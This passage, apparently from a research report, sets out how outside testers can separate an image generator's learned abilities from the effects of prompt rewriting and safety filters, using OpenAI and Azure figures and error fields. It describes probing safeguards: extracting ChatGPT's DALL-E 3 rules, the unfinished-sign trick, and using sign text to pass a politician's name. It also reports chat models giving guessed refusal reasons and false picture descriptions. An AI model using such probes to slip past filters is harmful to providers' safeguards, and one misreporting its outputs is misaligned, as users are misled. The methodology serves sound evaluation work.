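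Prompt rewriting weakens the evidence from a success less than the evidence from a failure. S cannot be larger than the highest g among the delivered prompts, so if users sometimes see the concept, at least one delivered prompt makes the generator draw it. This refutes a claim that the concept was removed for all inputs, even if the tester never finds out what the prompt was.

Silent retries are worse for the upper bound. The filtered service at the start of this section shows no pictures of the style and issues no refusals, so S and B are both zero and the bound would put g at zero. This is wrong because the service replaced the blocked pictures instead of issuing refusals. If a service might do this, a tester should use only the lower bound and allow that g could be close to 1.

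### What OpenAI's own figures show

OpenAI has published some of the numbers that outsiders would otherwise lack. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, it wrote 3,112 prompts across all its safety categories, meant to produce pictures that break its policies. It ran them in instant mode, without the reasoning that can turn a request into a safer one. An automated grader assessed each picture by a consensus of ten judgements.

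For each violating picture, OpenAI checked separately whether its prompt layer would have stopped the request and whether its image layer would have stopped the picture. The test therefore includes pictures that the live service would never have generated, which makes it possible to compare the generator's output with what users see.

The grader found that 685 of the 3,112 pictures, or 22.0%, broke a policy. The image layer caught 598 of them and the prompt layer caught 529. Together they caught 658. The other 27, which are 3.9% of the violating pictures and 0.9% of all the pictures, got past both layers. An outsider who sent the same prompts to the live service would see violating pictures at about one twenty-fifth of the generator's true rate.

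The outsider could also count refusals, but to interpret the count, they would need to know how many of the other 2,427 pictures, the harmless ones, the two layers would also have stopped. OpenAI's card does not report these false blocks. If there were none, the outsider's range would run from 0.9% to 22.0%, with the true rate at the top. If the layers also stopped a fifth of the harmless pictures, the upper end would rise to about 37.6%. The outsider could not tell which case applied.

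The 22.0% figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because OpenAI chose both the grader and the filters, and the two may miss some of the same violating pictures. Ten judgements would not fix this because, according to Mahran's theory, an evaluator cannot report a difference that it doesn't detect, and a second observer helps only if it can tell apart things that the first one can't. The figure also averages over very different prompts. The generator might draw a violating picture every time for some of them and never for others, so 22.0% is not its rate for any single concept, such as nudity. OpenAI designed the prompts to cause trouble and says that they do not represent ordinary use.

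The ratio of one to twenty-five also depends on the test. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again in September 2026, as a baseline for version 2.5, 1.64% of the prompts led to a violating picture that the service would have shown, and its filters blocked another 23.1%. If every blocked request would have produced a violating picture, an outsider would have measured about one fifteenth of the generator's actual rate. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. Both ratios are less certain than the general conclusion that an outside tester can easily underestimate how often such a generator produces violating pictures by a factor of ten or more.

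### Pictures that both layers would have stopped

The same figures show that both layers caught 469 of the pictures. This is the sum of the pictures each layer caught (598 and 529) minus the 658 that at least one of them caught.

| | Image layer catches it | Image layer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer catches it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer misses it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

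There may be no single answer to which filter caused a refusal. OpenAI's layers would have stopped 658 violating pictures, and for 469 of them (about 71%), either the prompt layer or the image layer would have been enough on its own. A common way to find a cause is to remove it and see whether the result changes. If OpenAI had switched off either layer, the other would still have blocked the request or the picture, so this test would suggest that neither layer caused the block, even though together they did.

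When both layers would block a request, the one that runs first blocks it, so the number of blocks recorded for each layer depends on their order. In the live service the prompt layer runs first, so a log of these requests would show 529 blocks by the prompt layer and 129 by the image layer. With the same generator and filters but the order reversed, the image layer would block 598 and the prompt layer 60.

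The overlap also makes it risky to judge a filter by switching it off. With both layers on, 27 violating pictures reach users. That number would rise to 87 without the prompt layer, 156 without the image layer, and 685 without either. Together the filters therefore hide 658 pictures, but adding the increases from removing each one separately (60 and 129) gives only 189. A company could truthfully report that removing one filter made little difference while the other was still hiding most of the violating pictures the generator can make.

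An outsider also cannot multiply the layers' separate miss rates to find how many violating pictures get past both. The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If those misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both layers, but 27 did. The difference is small and could partly be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if some requests are hard for both layers to detect.

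OpenAI's card does not specify whether the prompt layer's 529 catches come from the early safety classifiers, the monitor at the generator's input, or both. If both contributed, even more pictures may have had several possible causes of a block.

### Figures that hide the blocks

OpenAI's September card gives the three counts needed for the bound (safe pictures, blocks and violating pictures shown) and also breaks them down by type of content. The table below applies the bound to the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, treating each category as an average over whatever prompts the generator received and assuming that the service does not silently replace blocked pictures.

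| Type of prompt | Violating pictures shown | Blocked | Range for the generator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 89.1% | 0.5% to 89.6% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 16.3% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 15.4% | 0% to 15.4% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 11.9% | 0.4% to 12.3% |

For prompts about hate symbols and similar content, the range is narrow enough to show that the generator usually draws something acceptable, whatever the filters do. For sexual content, the counts are consistent with a generator that almost never draws it and also with one that draws it nine times out of ten.

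OpenAI calls the blocked column "Unsafe Generation Blocked", which suggests that every blocked request would have produced a violating picture. If so, the generator's rate of violating pictures is at the top of each range, 89.6% for sexual prompts. But the card defines the column only as adversarial prompts that the moderation system blocked, so it may include some that would have produced harmless pictures. The card does not specify which meaning applies, and readers need to know that to judge whether the generator has lost the ability to draw sexual content.

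The extremism row has both kinds of uncertainty. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Even if the service showed violating pictures for 7% of such prompts, there would be roughly a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 39 attempts. Testing a few thousand more prompts would largely remove that uncertainty, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the blocked 15.4%.

A shown rate is even harder to interpret by itself. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the release of Images 2.6, reports that OpenAI ran 3,077 difficult prompts and gave the rate of violating output that its safeguards failed to block as 1.72% for one version and 2.14% for the other. OpenAI said the overall differences from version 2.5 were not statistically significant. Without the blocked share, these rates give only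 a lower bound on what the generators can do. A model that had lost most of its ability to draw prohibited content could have the same 1.72% rate as a model that had lost none.

### How much a clean test is worth

Real filters leak, so with enough prompts a tester should eventually tell a filtered generator from an erased one. How many prompts it takes depends on the leak. If users see the concept at a rate S, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

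1 − (1 − S)ⁿ

If violating pictures appear at the rate in OpenAI's April test (27 in 3,112), a tester needs about 344 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Seeing none in that many prompts is some evidence that the generator cannot make them, because a generator without that ability would be about twenty times more likely to give this result than the service OpenAI tested.

Now suppose that OpenAI improves its filters until they miss only one violating picture in a thousand, while the generator still draws them for 22% of these prompts. A tester would then need about 13,600 prompts for the same 95% chance of seeing a violating picture, and a clean run of 344 would hardly be evidence of removal. Testers don't normally know how often the filters miss, so they can't tell whether a clean run is good evidence of removal or almost worthless. Better filters also make it harder for outsiders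 to check whether a company has removed anything from the weights, even when it has.

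## Finding out which prompt the generator received

When a tester types an illustrator's name into a service that rewrites prompts, the rewriter may remove the name before the prompt reaches the generator. If it does, the picture is no evidence of how the generator responds to the name. Some interfaces return the prompt the generator received with the picture, so the tester can read it. Others return only the picture, and the tester has to look for indirect signs of rewriting.

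### Which routes return the prompt

When OpenAI and Microsoft return the prompt the generator received, they put it in a text field called revised_prompt. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for its image API, defines the field as the revised prompt "used to generate the image". DALL-E 3's API sent prompts through GPT-4 by default and returned GPT-4's version in this field. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same default on Azure, where customers could not switch the rewriting off.

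In Microsoft's example, a language model expands the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to more than 80 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier. Someone who saw only the picture might think the image generator had learned that Mount Rainier stands behind Seattle, when the language model had added the mountain to the prompt. Microsoft's rewriting instructions also included safety guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted characters and sexual content, among other things.

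For the GPT Image models, whether a developer can see the revised prompt depends on the API. A developer can send a prompt directly to the image model through the Image API, but these models do not return revised_prompt there. In the Responses API, a general-purpose language model handles the conversation and calls the image model as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the documentation page for that tool, the language model automatically revises the prompt and the tool call returns the revision. That page covers models up to gpt-image-2. A newer OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, describes the same two options for version 2.5.

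In the tool page's example, a user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The request doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. A tester who wanted to know how the generator handles ambiguous wording would be testing the language model instead.

| Route | Rewriting by default | Record of the delivered prompt |
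|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API (withdrawn) | Yes, by GPT-4 | revised_prompt |
| DALL-E 3 on Azure (withdrawn) | Yes, and customers could not switch it off | revised_prompt |
| GPT Image models through the Image API | None described | None |
| GPT Image models as a tool in the Responses API | Yes, by the language model that calls the tool | revised_prompt |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 in thinking mode | Yes, at least for adversarial requests | None described |

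The tool route gives the tester a record of the prompt, but the language model always rewrites the prompt first. Developers can force the model to call the image tool, which prevents a text-only reply but not the rewriting. The direct route may deliver the prompt exactly as typed, but the tester has no proof that it did.

DALL-E 3's `revised_prompt` field now matters mainly for judging older tests. A reader can check which prompt the generator received if the testers saved that field, but otherwise it is probably too late to find out.

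### What the field can leave out

The Image API returns a revised_prompt with each picture. If a filter blocks the request, the API returns no picture and so no revised_prompt. The blocked requests may well be the ones in which the rewritten prompt kept the tested name.

The field also contains only text. Users of the tool can upload pictures or ask for changes to an earlier one, as in OpenAI's example "Now make it look realistic". Those pictures affect the result along with the words, so a complete log has to include them.

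Some changes happen after the rewriter finishes. DALL-E 3's retry for racy pictures reused the same prompt, so if the field recorded only the text, its contents would be the same with or without the retry. The GPT Image models may not have a complete written prompt to return, because a model that handles both text and pictures can do some of the interpreting internally.

A missing `revised_prompt` field is hard to interpret. Microsoft tells Azure customers that if a deployment doesn't return the field, prompt transformation isn't available for that model, but this applies only to that feature on Microsoft's platform. On OpenAI's own API, a missing field could mean that nothing rewrote the prompt or that the service doesn't report the rewriting.

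Rewriting is also partly random, as Microsoft notes, so the same typed prompt can reach the generator in a different form each time. A tester therefore needs to record the rewritten prompt for every request, even when repeating the same typed prompt.

### Detecting rewriting without a record

The best-known case of users uncovering a hidden prompt change involves DALL-E 2. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that the service would produce more diverse pictures of people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. It said the change worked at the level of the system but did not show users the altered prompts. Some users entered unfinished prompts such as "a person holding a sign that says", and words such as "black" or "female" appeared on some of the signs. The service had probably added these words to the end of the prompt, and the generator drew them as the text of the sign. Fabian Offert and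 Thao Phan discuss OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias in DALL-E 2 in *A Sign That Spells* (2022).

If the sign shows a word the user never typed, that is good evidence that the service added text to the prompt, especially if the word keeps appearing. A blank or garbled sign is much weaker evidence that nothing was added, because the service might put the added text elsewhere in the prompt and DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling. The trick may also fail on newer services, where a language model would probably complete the unfinished sentence.

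Testers can also ask the language model for its instructions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduced the text ChatGPT gave when users asked for its rules on DALL-E 3. Different accounts received the same text, which suggests that ChatGPT had not made it up, but OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Even genuine instructions show only what the rewriter was supposed to do, and language models don't always follow their instructions.

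Under one of the reported rules, GPT-4 was to leave a person's name unchanged if it would appear only as text in the picture. With the sign trick, a politician's name could therefore reach the generator even if GPT-4 would remove it from a request for his portrait. Seeing the name on the sign would not show that the service passes names along in general.

Token counts might also show whether a prompt was rewritten, although this is untested. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and OpenAI reports how many text tokens were in the input prompt for GPT Image models. A tester could send the same prompt many times and compare the reported counts with the count for the typed text. If the reported count was always higher by the same amount, the service might be adding fixed text around every prompt, while a difference that varied between runs would suggest a rewriter.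 But the reported count might cover only what the user sent, and then it couldn't reveal either kind of change. At best, it shows that the prompt's length changed, not which words did.

### When the generator never receives the name

OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL-E 3 gives examples of rewritten prompts that could mislead a tester. A request for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, with a floral shirt, shorts and a ukulele, became a request for "a political leader" in the same scene. A request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became one for "a well-respected elderly black politician" in the same suit. A tester who got a picture of an unfamiliar man with a ukulele might conclude that OpenAI had removed the generator's ability to depict Kim, although the generator had never received his name.

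These examples fit the instructions that The Decoder published. GPT-4 was supposed to silently replace the names of real people, even when the user asked it not to change the prompt. The rule also covered misspelled names and titles that might identify someone, so "president" would become "politician".

The reported rule for artists covered anyone whose last work was less than 100 years old, making it much broader than the rule for living artists in OpenAI's card. GPT-4 was to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. For example, it might replace a contemporary illustrator's name with "whimsical, muted and intricate", "modern picture-book art" and "watercolour". The picture would then show how well the generator follows GPT-4's description of her style.

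GPT-4 was instructed to delete references to artists it didn't know. Prompts naming a little-known illustrator might therefore produce a generic picture every time, even if the generator had learned her style well. Someone testing whether the generator had learned her work could easily conclude that it had been removed from the model, when GPT-4 had only deleted the reference to her from the prompt.

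OpenAI also writes in the card that the early version of DALL-E 3 "could reliably generate" public figures, in some cases in response to direct requests. But when OpenAI tested that version with its mitigations switched on, using 500 GPT-4-written prompts that requested public figures, only 2.5% of the pictures showed one. OpenAI looked for faces with a classifier, used GPT-4 to identify them and had people review the results.

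Name replacement probably explains much of the gap, but this is an inference, because OpenAI does not break the result down by cause. The Kim and Mandela examples support this inference, since OpenAI labels the original prompts as synthetic and shows the modified versions beside them. OpenAI also says it added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures after the early trial, so rewriting was probably one of the few safeguards active earlier.

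Other explanations are possible. A longer blocklist implies that a shorter one already existed. OpenAI's claim about direct requests covers only "certain figures", and GPT-4 may have named many people whom the generator drew badly. The denominator is also unclear, because 2.5% of exactly 500 pictures would be 12.5, and the system may have refused some of the prompts. Even so, anyone who saw only the 2.5% result would probably conclude that the generator could hardly draw public figures, which is the opposite of what OpenAI reports.

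The card gives a very similar percentage for the early trial, where about 3,500 pictures, or less than 2.6%, contained public figures. That is the share among users' ordinary requests, most of which presumably didn't ask for anyone famous, so the two percentages measure different things.

Even when GPT-4 removed Kim's or Mandela's name from a prompt, the words it substituted or left around the name could apparently be enough for the early version to draw a public figure, as with the LeBron James prompt. This makes both successes and failures harder to interpret.

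### An experiment on rewriting

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how prompt rewriting affects results on a harmless task. They recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023, and 1,893 met the conditions for the analysis. Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to make an image service reproduce it, with at least ten attempts. Participants earned a base payment of $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

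The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems without revealing which:

- DALL-E 2, which by their account received prompts as typed.
- DALL-E 3 with GPT-4's default rewriting.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone.

The hidden instruction, adapted from one that OpenAI suggested in its documentation, ended "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS". GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts that included it.

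The researchers measured the size of the changes with a token-sort ratio, which puts the words of each text in alphabetical order and scores how closely the two lists match, with 100 for an exact match. The average was 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. With the instruction, the 41% of prompts that came through unchanged scored 100 and the rest averaged 61, so when GPT-4 did not follow the instruction, it usually made substantial changes.

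The researchers then generated ten pictures from each prompt and used CLIP to measure their similarity to the target. Participants with the hidden instruction scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. With default rewriting the gain was 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

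Both DALL-E 3 groups used the same generator, so testing only the default service would have underestimated the generator's advantage over DALL-E 2 by more than half. Rewriting may have reduced that advantage by even more, because the comparison group's prompts were also rewritten most of the time.

The 58% reflects both GPT-4's rewriting and the way participants adjusted their prompts after seeing each picture. People whose prompts GPT-4 changed heavily may have learned less from each attempt. Such learning mattered a good deal in this experiment. When Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 with the hidden instruction, similarity rose by 0.0084, about half of the full gain. They attribute the other half to people writing better prompts for the newer model.

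Rerunning saved prompts this way is also useful for removal tests, because it keeps the tester's own learning out of the comparison. But it holds constant only what the tester typed, so any rewriter on the route can still deliver different prompts between runs.

The targets were ordinary stock pictures, so GPT-4 had little policy reason to alter the prompts. It might ignore the instruction more often when a prompt contains a name it is supposed to remove. The reported ChatGPT rules suggest this, but the experiment used the API, where GPT-4 may have had different instructions.

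### Checking whether a rewrite keeps the meaning

A tester can't tell from a similarity score whether the rewrite kept the important word. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words, so their token-sort ratio is 100. A long prompt in which GPT-4 changed only the illustrator's name would also score close to 100, even though the change would ruin a test of her style.

Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, an audit of how researchers evaluate systems that turn text into 3D scenes. They used a language model to write ten paraphrases of each of 50 prompts, each intended to keep the prompt's meaning. They then used two language models to check whether each paraphrase preserved every requirement of the original, including objects, counts, positions and style.

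One judge accepted 245 of the 500 rewrites and the other accepted 238, both slightly under half. They agreed on 376, about 75%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, but jointly accepted only 180. In a typical rejection, the rewrite had changed "a bar" to "a pub" or "a tavern".

Many people would accept that one, and Lam and colleagues caution that automated judgements are not human judgements. One of the models used as judges had also written the paraphrases. The paraphrases were written for research, so the acceptance rate may be quite different for the rewriter in a commercial image service.

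Each rewrite is stored with a similarity score, but keeping only those with high scores would not have given a tester the more faithful ones. The rewrites one judge accepted averaged 0.236, and those it rejected averaged 0.237. The rewrites the other judge rejected scored slightly higher than those it accepted. For a removal test, it is safer to search each delivered prompt for the exact name and then read the prompt.

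### Instant and thinking modes

How a request is handled can greatly change what a generator produces. In OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the rate of violating pictures before filtering was 22.0% in instant mode and 6.7% (464 of 6,944) in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model's training in making requests safe.

The second total is larger because the first run in thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again. Since 6,944 is not a multiple of the original 3,112, some prompts probably contributed more pictures than others, but that could hardly account for a threefold difference.

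In the notation of the previous section, the rate before filtering is the sum of r(x′ | x) · g(x′) over every prompt x′ that might reach the generator. Thinking mode can lower this sum without changing the generator, by changing r, the chance that request x reaches it as x′. If thinking mode rewrote about 70% of the requests that would otherwise have produced a violating picture into safe ones, the rate would fall from 22.0% to 6.7%. The lower rate is therefore no evidence that the generator has lost an ability.

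It doesn't prove that the generator is unchanged either. OpenAI refers to a "thinking mode checkpoint", meaning a saved set of weights, so the two modes may not share all their weights. OpenAI has not published the transformed requests. If it did, an outsider could compare the two modes on only the transformed requests that still contained the prohibited content.

Filtering almost completely hides the difference from users:

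| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of these that the filters catch | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that users would see | 0.87% | 0.84% |

An end-to-end test would find the two modes about equally safe, although one produces more than three times as many violating pictures as the other before filtering. The filters do worse in thinking mode, perhaps because that mode makes the most obvious requests safe and leaves the subtler ones, which are harder to catch. OpenAI's September card for version 2.5 does not separate the modes, so it can't show whether the pattern continued.

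### Logging the prompts and separating the groups

On a route that returns revised_prompt, a tester should save the typed prompt, the delivered prompt, any input pictures and the result of every request, including refusals. The tester should also log the date and model name, because filters and rewriting rules change over time. The tester then marks whether each delivered prompt still contains the tested name, preferably before looking at the generated pictures, so that they can't influence the marking.

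Suppose a tester sends 200 requests that name the illustrator and gets these results:

| What happened to her name | Requests | Pictures in her style |
|---|---|---|
| It survived | 30 | 12 |
| The rewriter replaced or deleted it | 120 | 3 |
| Unknown, because the service refused | 50 | None shown |

Users see her style in 40% of requests when her name reaches the generator and a picture comes back, but in 2.5% when the rewriter removes her name. Across all requests the rate is 7.5%, which looks as if the generator can barely reproduce her style. The combined rate hides the generator's strong response to her name because many of the prompts no longer contained it.

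The refusals could raise or lower the 40% rate. If all 50 carried her name and none would have produced her style, the generator's rate for delivered prompts with her name would be 12 in 80, or 15%. If all 50 would have produced it, the rate would be 62 in 80, or 77.5%. Even this range assumes that the service doesn't silently replace blocked pictures.

Separating the groups also introduces selection, because whether the rewriter keeps the name may depend on the request. Her name might remain mostly in prompts for posters announcing her exhibition, where it is only text to be written in the picture. These prompts don't request her style, so they would make the generator look less capable than it is. Or her name might remain mostly in long prompts that already describe her style in detail. The description could then account for some of the 12 successes, making the generator's response to her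 name look stronger than it is.

Repeating each typed prompt many times helps, because the rewriter varies randomly and will sometimes keep the name and sometimes drop it. The tester can then compare pictures made with and without the name from the same request. The rest of the rewritten prompt may also differ, so a closer comparison is to take a rewritten prompt that kept the name, make a copy with an invented name, and submit both. These may be rewritten again, but the tester can check the new records to see whether the other words still match. Discarding the pairs that don't match is another form of selection, so the tester should report how many there were.

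The overall figure of 7.5% also belongs in the results. It counts every request, so it avoids the selection problem, and it is the right number for a claim about what the service shows its users.

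## Reading a refusal

The 50 refusals in the illustrator example could have come from several parts of the service. ChatGPT might have declined to call the generator, or a filter might have stopped the request or withheld the picture. A tester who records all of these as "failed" can't work out later which involved the generator. It is better to give each response a code as it arrives and save the full error message.

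### A code for each response

Six codes cover nearly every response that lacks the requested content:

| Code | What the tester sees | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-model refusal | A text reply, with no call to the image tool | Nothing, because the generator never ran |
| Blocked before generation | An error that places the block at the input | Nothing, because the generator never ran |
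| Picture withheld | An error that places the block at the output | Weak evidence that the generator drew the content |
| Silent substitution | A picture of something else, from a delivered prompt that no longer asks for the concept | Nothing about the prompt as typed |
| Poor rendering | A picture that lacks the concept or shows it badly, from a delivered prompt that still asks for it | Some evidence that the generator is weak on that prompt |
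| Technical error | A rate limit, timeout, failed login or malformed request | Nothing |

Only poor rendering counts against the generator. A tester needs to see the prompt the generator received to distinguish poor rendering from a silent substitution in the prompt. If the access route doesn't return that prompt, the accurate code is "concept missing, cause unknown". The same code applies if the service might have steered a second attempt away from the concept.

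A safety measure is easy to confuse with a limit in what the generator has learned. A commenter on *Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation*, a forum post from that model's launch, had great difficulty getting a hand to touch the blade of a sword, but no trouble with a wooden toy sword. The commenter blamed a safety measure, and the result with the toy sword makes that plausible. But pictures of people gripping a real sword by the blade are presumably rare, so the generator may instead have learned that hands go on the hilt.

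Technical errors are common enough that testers need a rule for resending requests. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models* lists a default quota of five pictures a minute for GPT Image models on Azure, so a test of 200 prompts takes at least 40 minutes, and a faster script will get rate-limit errors. The tester can resend the affected requests up to a fixed number of times and report any that never succeed. If the tester resends a blocked request, however, each attempt should count as a separate trial, because the refusal rate comes out too low when a later success replaces the block in the log.

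The codes also determine how each response is counted when calculating the range for the generator's rate. For a claim about the prompt as typed, only poor renderings are counted with the pictures that don't show the concept. Silent substitutions are counted with the refusals, because in both cases the tester doesn't know what the generator would have drawn from that prompt.

### What error messages reveal

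OpenAI's API can tell a developer whether a block came before or after generation. In its guide to version 2.5, OpenAI gives the error code for a blocked request as `moderation_blocked`. The error may also contain a field called `moderation_stage`, which has three possible values:

- `input` means that the block came from the prompt or other request inputs.
- `output` means that it came from a generated picture or a later check on the output.
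- `unknown` is for rare cases in which the source is hard to determine.

A second field gives broad categories such as "sexual" or "violence", without the filter's internal labels or scores. Both fields are optional, so the stage will be missing for some blocks. OpenAI advises developers to show users a generic message and keep the details in their own logs, so someone testing through another company's app will often see less than the app's developer does.

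Azure distinguishes blocked prompts from withheld pictures less clearly. In Microsoft's examples, both have the error code `contentFilter`, and only the message differs. The message is "Your task failed as a result of our safety system" for a prompt and begins "Generated image was filtered" for a picture. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft lists a different code, `content_policy_violation`, for both. A script that saves only the code would lose the distinction.

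For DALL-E 3 on Azure, the sample response in Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* has separate fields for the prompt filter's and content filter's results, next to the revised prompt. Microsoft's samples for the GPT Image models show neither filter field. The DALL-E 3 page also says that content filtering came after the rewriting, so an input block applied to GPT-4's version of the prompt, and the tester's own words might have passed.

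These annotations did not always explain the block. CodeKidz (2024), in *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, posted an Azure error for a blocked request in which all four harm categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence) were rated "safe" and none was marked as filtered. The revised prompt was "A basic stick figure that resembles the supplied sketch." A month later, Apoorv Circus (2024), in *DALL-E 3 Error*, reported a block on "depict goku versus naruto", a fight between two anime characters. The only annotation was a negative result for jailbreaking (an attempt to get round the safeguards).

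Both are unverified reports from users. A filter outside the listed categories could explain them, such as a rule on copyrighted characters in the anime case. The stick-figure error also contains a revised prompt, so at least some blocked requests on Azure left a record of the rewriter's output. Anyone judging an old DALL-E 3 test should ask whether the testers kept their error messages.

Some blocks depend on who is asking. Azure blocks photorealistic pictures of minors by default, but Microsoft automatically approves enterprise-tier customers to generate them and lets others apply. In ChatGPT, OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to users it believes are under 18. Two testers could get different refusal rates from the same weights, so a log should include the account type.

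An uploaded photograph can cause an input block too. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, and it built a classifier to recognise them. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children. In its test, the classifier correctly labelled only 77.6% of 919 photorealistic adults. A tester who uploads photographs of consenting young adults might therefore get blocks unrelated to the content being tested.

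### Why an input block is uninformative

It is tempting to treat an output block as a sign that the generator has an ability and an input block as a sign that it lacks one. The counts of violating pictures in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show why the second half is wrong. With the prompt layer acting first, the blocks divide like this:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
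| Violating pictures that the filters would stop | 658 | 406 |
| Stopped at the prompt | 529 (80%) | 222 (55%) |
| Stopped only at the picture | 129 (20%) | 184 (45%) |

The generator drew a violating picture for every request in this table, so all 529 input blocks in the first column hid something the generator could do. A tester who counted only output blocks as hints of ability would have missed four-fifths of the cases in instant mode. The split between input and output blocks also differs considerably between modes, although both have the same kinds of filter.

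An input block can't count as evidence of ability either, because OpenAI does not report how many harmless requests the prompt layer would also have stopped.

### When the service withholds a finished picture

An output block shows that the generator produced an image and a filter blocked it. How strongly this suggests that the image contained the concept depends partly on how often the filter raises false alarms. In figures OpenAI published in 2023, its classifier for racy images flagged 88.1% of the racy images in one test set and 10.4% of the others. Each flag therefore multiplies the odds that an image is racy by 0.881 / 0.104, or about 8.5.

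That is a substantial increase, but it may start from a low base:

| Share of the generator's pictures that are racy | Share that the filter withholds | Share of withheld pictures that are racy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 48% |
| 50% | 49% | 89% |

If a generator rarely draws racy pictures, most of the pictures withheld by its filter are not racy. A single output block is therefore weak evidence that the generator can draw nudity. Even a correct flag may be for a suggestive pose, because "racy" covers more than nudity.

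With many output blocks, a tester who knows the filter's error rates can correct for them. Let w be the share of finished pictures that the filter withholds, d the share of racy pictures it catches and f its false-alarm rate. The withheld pictures are the racy ones it catches plus the false alarms:

w = d · g + f · (1 − g)

Solving for g, the generator's rate, gives

g = (w − f) / (d − f)

If the filter withholds 30% of finished pictures, g is about 25%. If it withholds 10%, false alarms alone could account for every withheld picture.

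The formula's weak point is f, which OpenAI measured at 10.4% on its own test pictures but is probably higher for borderline ones. A generator that could no longer draw nudity might draw a person in a swimsuit when asked for a nude, and the filter might well flag swimsuits more often than landscapes. If it flagged 30% of the swimsuit pictures, the formula would put the generator's rate of drawing nudes at 25% when the true rate was zero.

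To test whether output blocks indicate nudity, the tester can also send ordinary requests for swimmers and dancers as controls and count how many pictures are blocked. If the service withholds 30% of pictures for the target prompts and 28% for the controls, the blocks are little evidence of nudity. They would be much stronger evidence if the control rate were 3%. This comparison assumes that the filter's decision depends only on the picture, which may no longer be true. OpenAI trained the monitor for version 2.5 to reason about the intent of a prompt, so it might withhold a harmless picture because of the request behind it.

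False-alarm rates also change between versions. OpenAI's baseline racy classifier flagged 22.3% of the harmless pictures in that test set, more than twice the final version's rate. A similar improvement today would reduce output blocks even if the generator stayed the same, and an outsider might mistake the drop for a sign of removal. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 cards, for versions 2.0 and 2.5, gives the current monitor's false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't confidently apply the correction to those services.

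### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

ChatGPT usually explains a refusal, but the explanation may be partly a guess, even though it can sound authoritative. According to OpenAI's description of GPT-4o's pipeline, prompt blocking happens after ChatGPT has called the image tool, and output blocking happens after the image has been generated. In both cases, a component other than ChatGPT makes the decision. If ChatGPT receives only what the API gives developers, it receives at most the stage of the block and a broad category, so any more specific reason it gives is a guess.

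*Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation* includes a request from Patrick McKenzie, a user, for a picture of himself by a Florida sign with a fully clothed cartoon mermaid. ChatGPT speculated that the request might have hit a content filter despite "obviously being benign". That may have been right, but it didn't identify which filter acted or why.

McKenzie also tried to convert pictures to the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. By his account, ChatGPT gave him seven differently worded refusals on the grounds that policy ruled out images inspired by a real human. OpenAI's published policy was more permissive and allowed depictions of adult public figures and edits to photographs of adults, subject to safeguards. A classifier may have misread his photograph, or the rule against living artists' styles may have applied. The stated reason did not show which explanation was correct.

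Another user in the same post found that the model tended to draw clocks with the hands in the position common in watch advertisements. He reported that about half the time, the model's reply described the clock as showing the time he had asked for when it clearly didn't. A false description of a finished picture is easier to check than the cause of a refusal.

A refusal may not reflect a policy. When a user complained that the new generator would draw sexy men but not sexy women, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a bug and that such pictures should be allowed. A chat model asked to explain one of those refusals might have produced a plausible rule that OpenAI had never adopted.

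These anecdotes from the launch of one model don't give an error rate. If the route supplies both an explanation and an error record, a tester could estimate the rate by checking how often the two agree on the stage and category. A simpler check is to repeat the request in new conversations. If the reasons the model gives contradict one another, some must be wrong, but agreement might only mean that the model makes the same guess each time.

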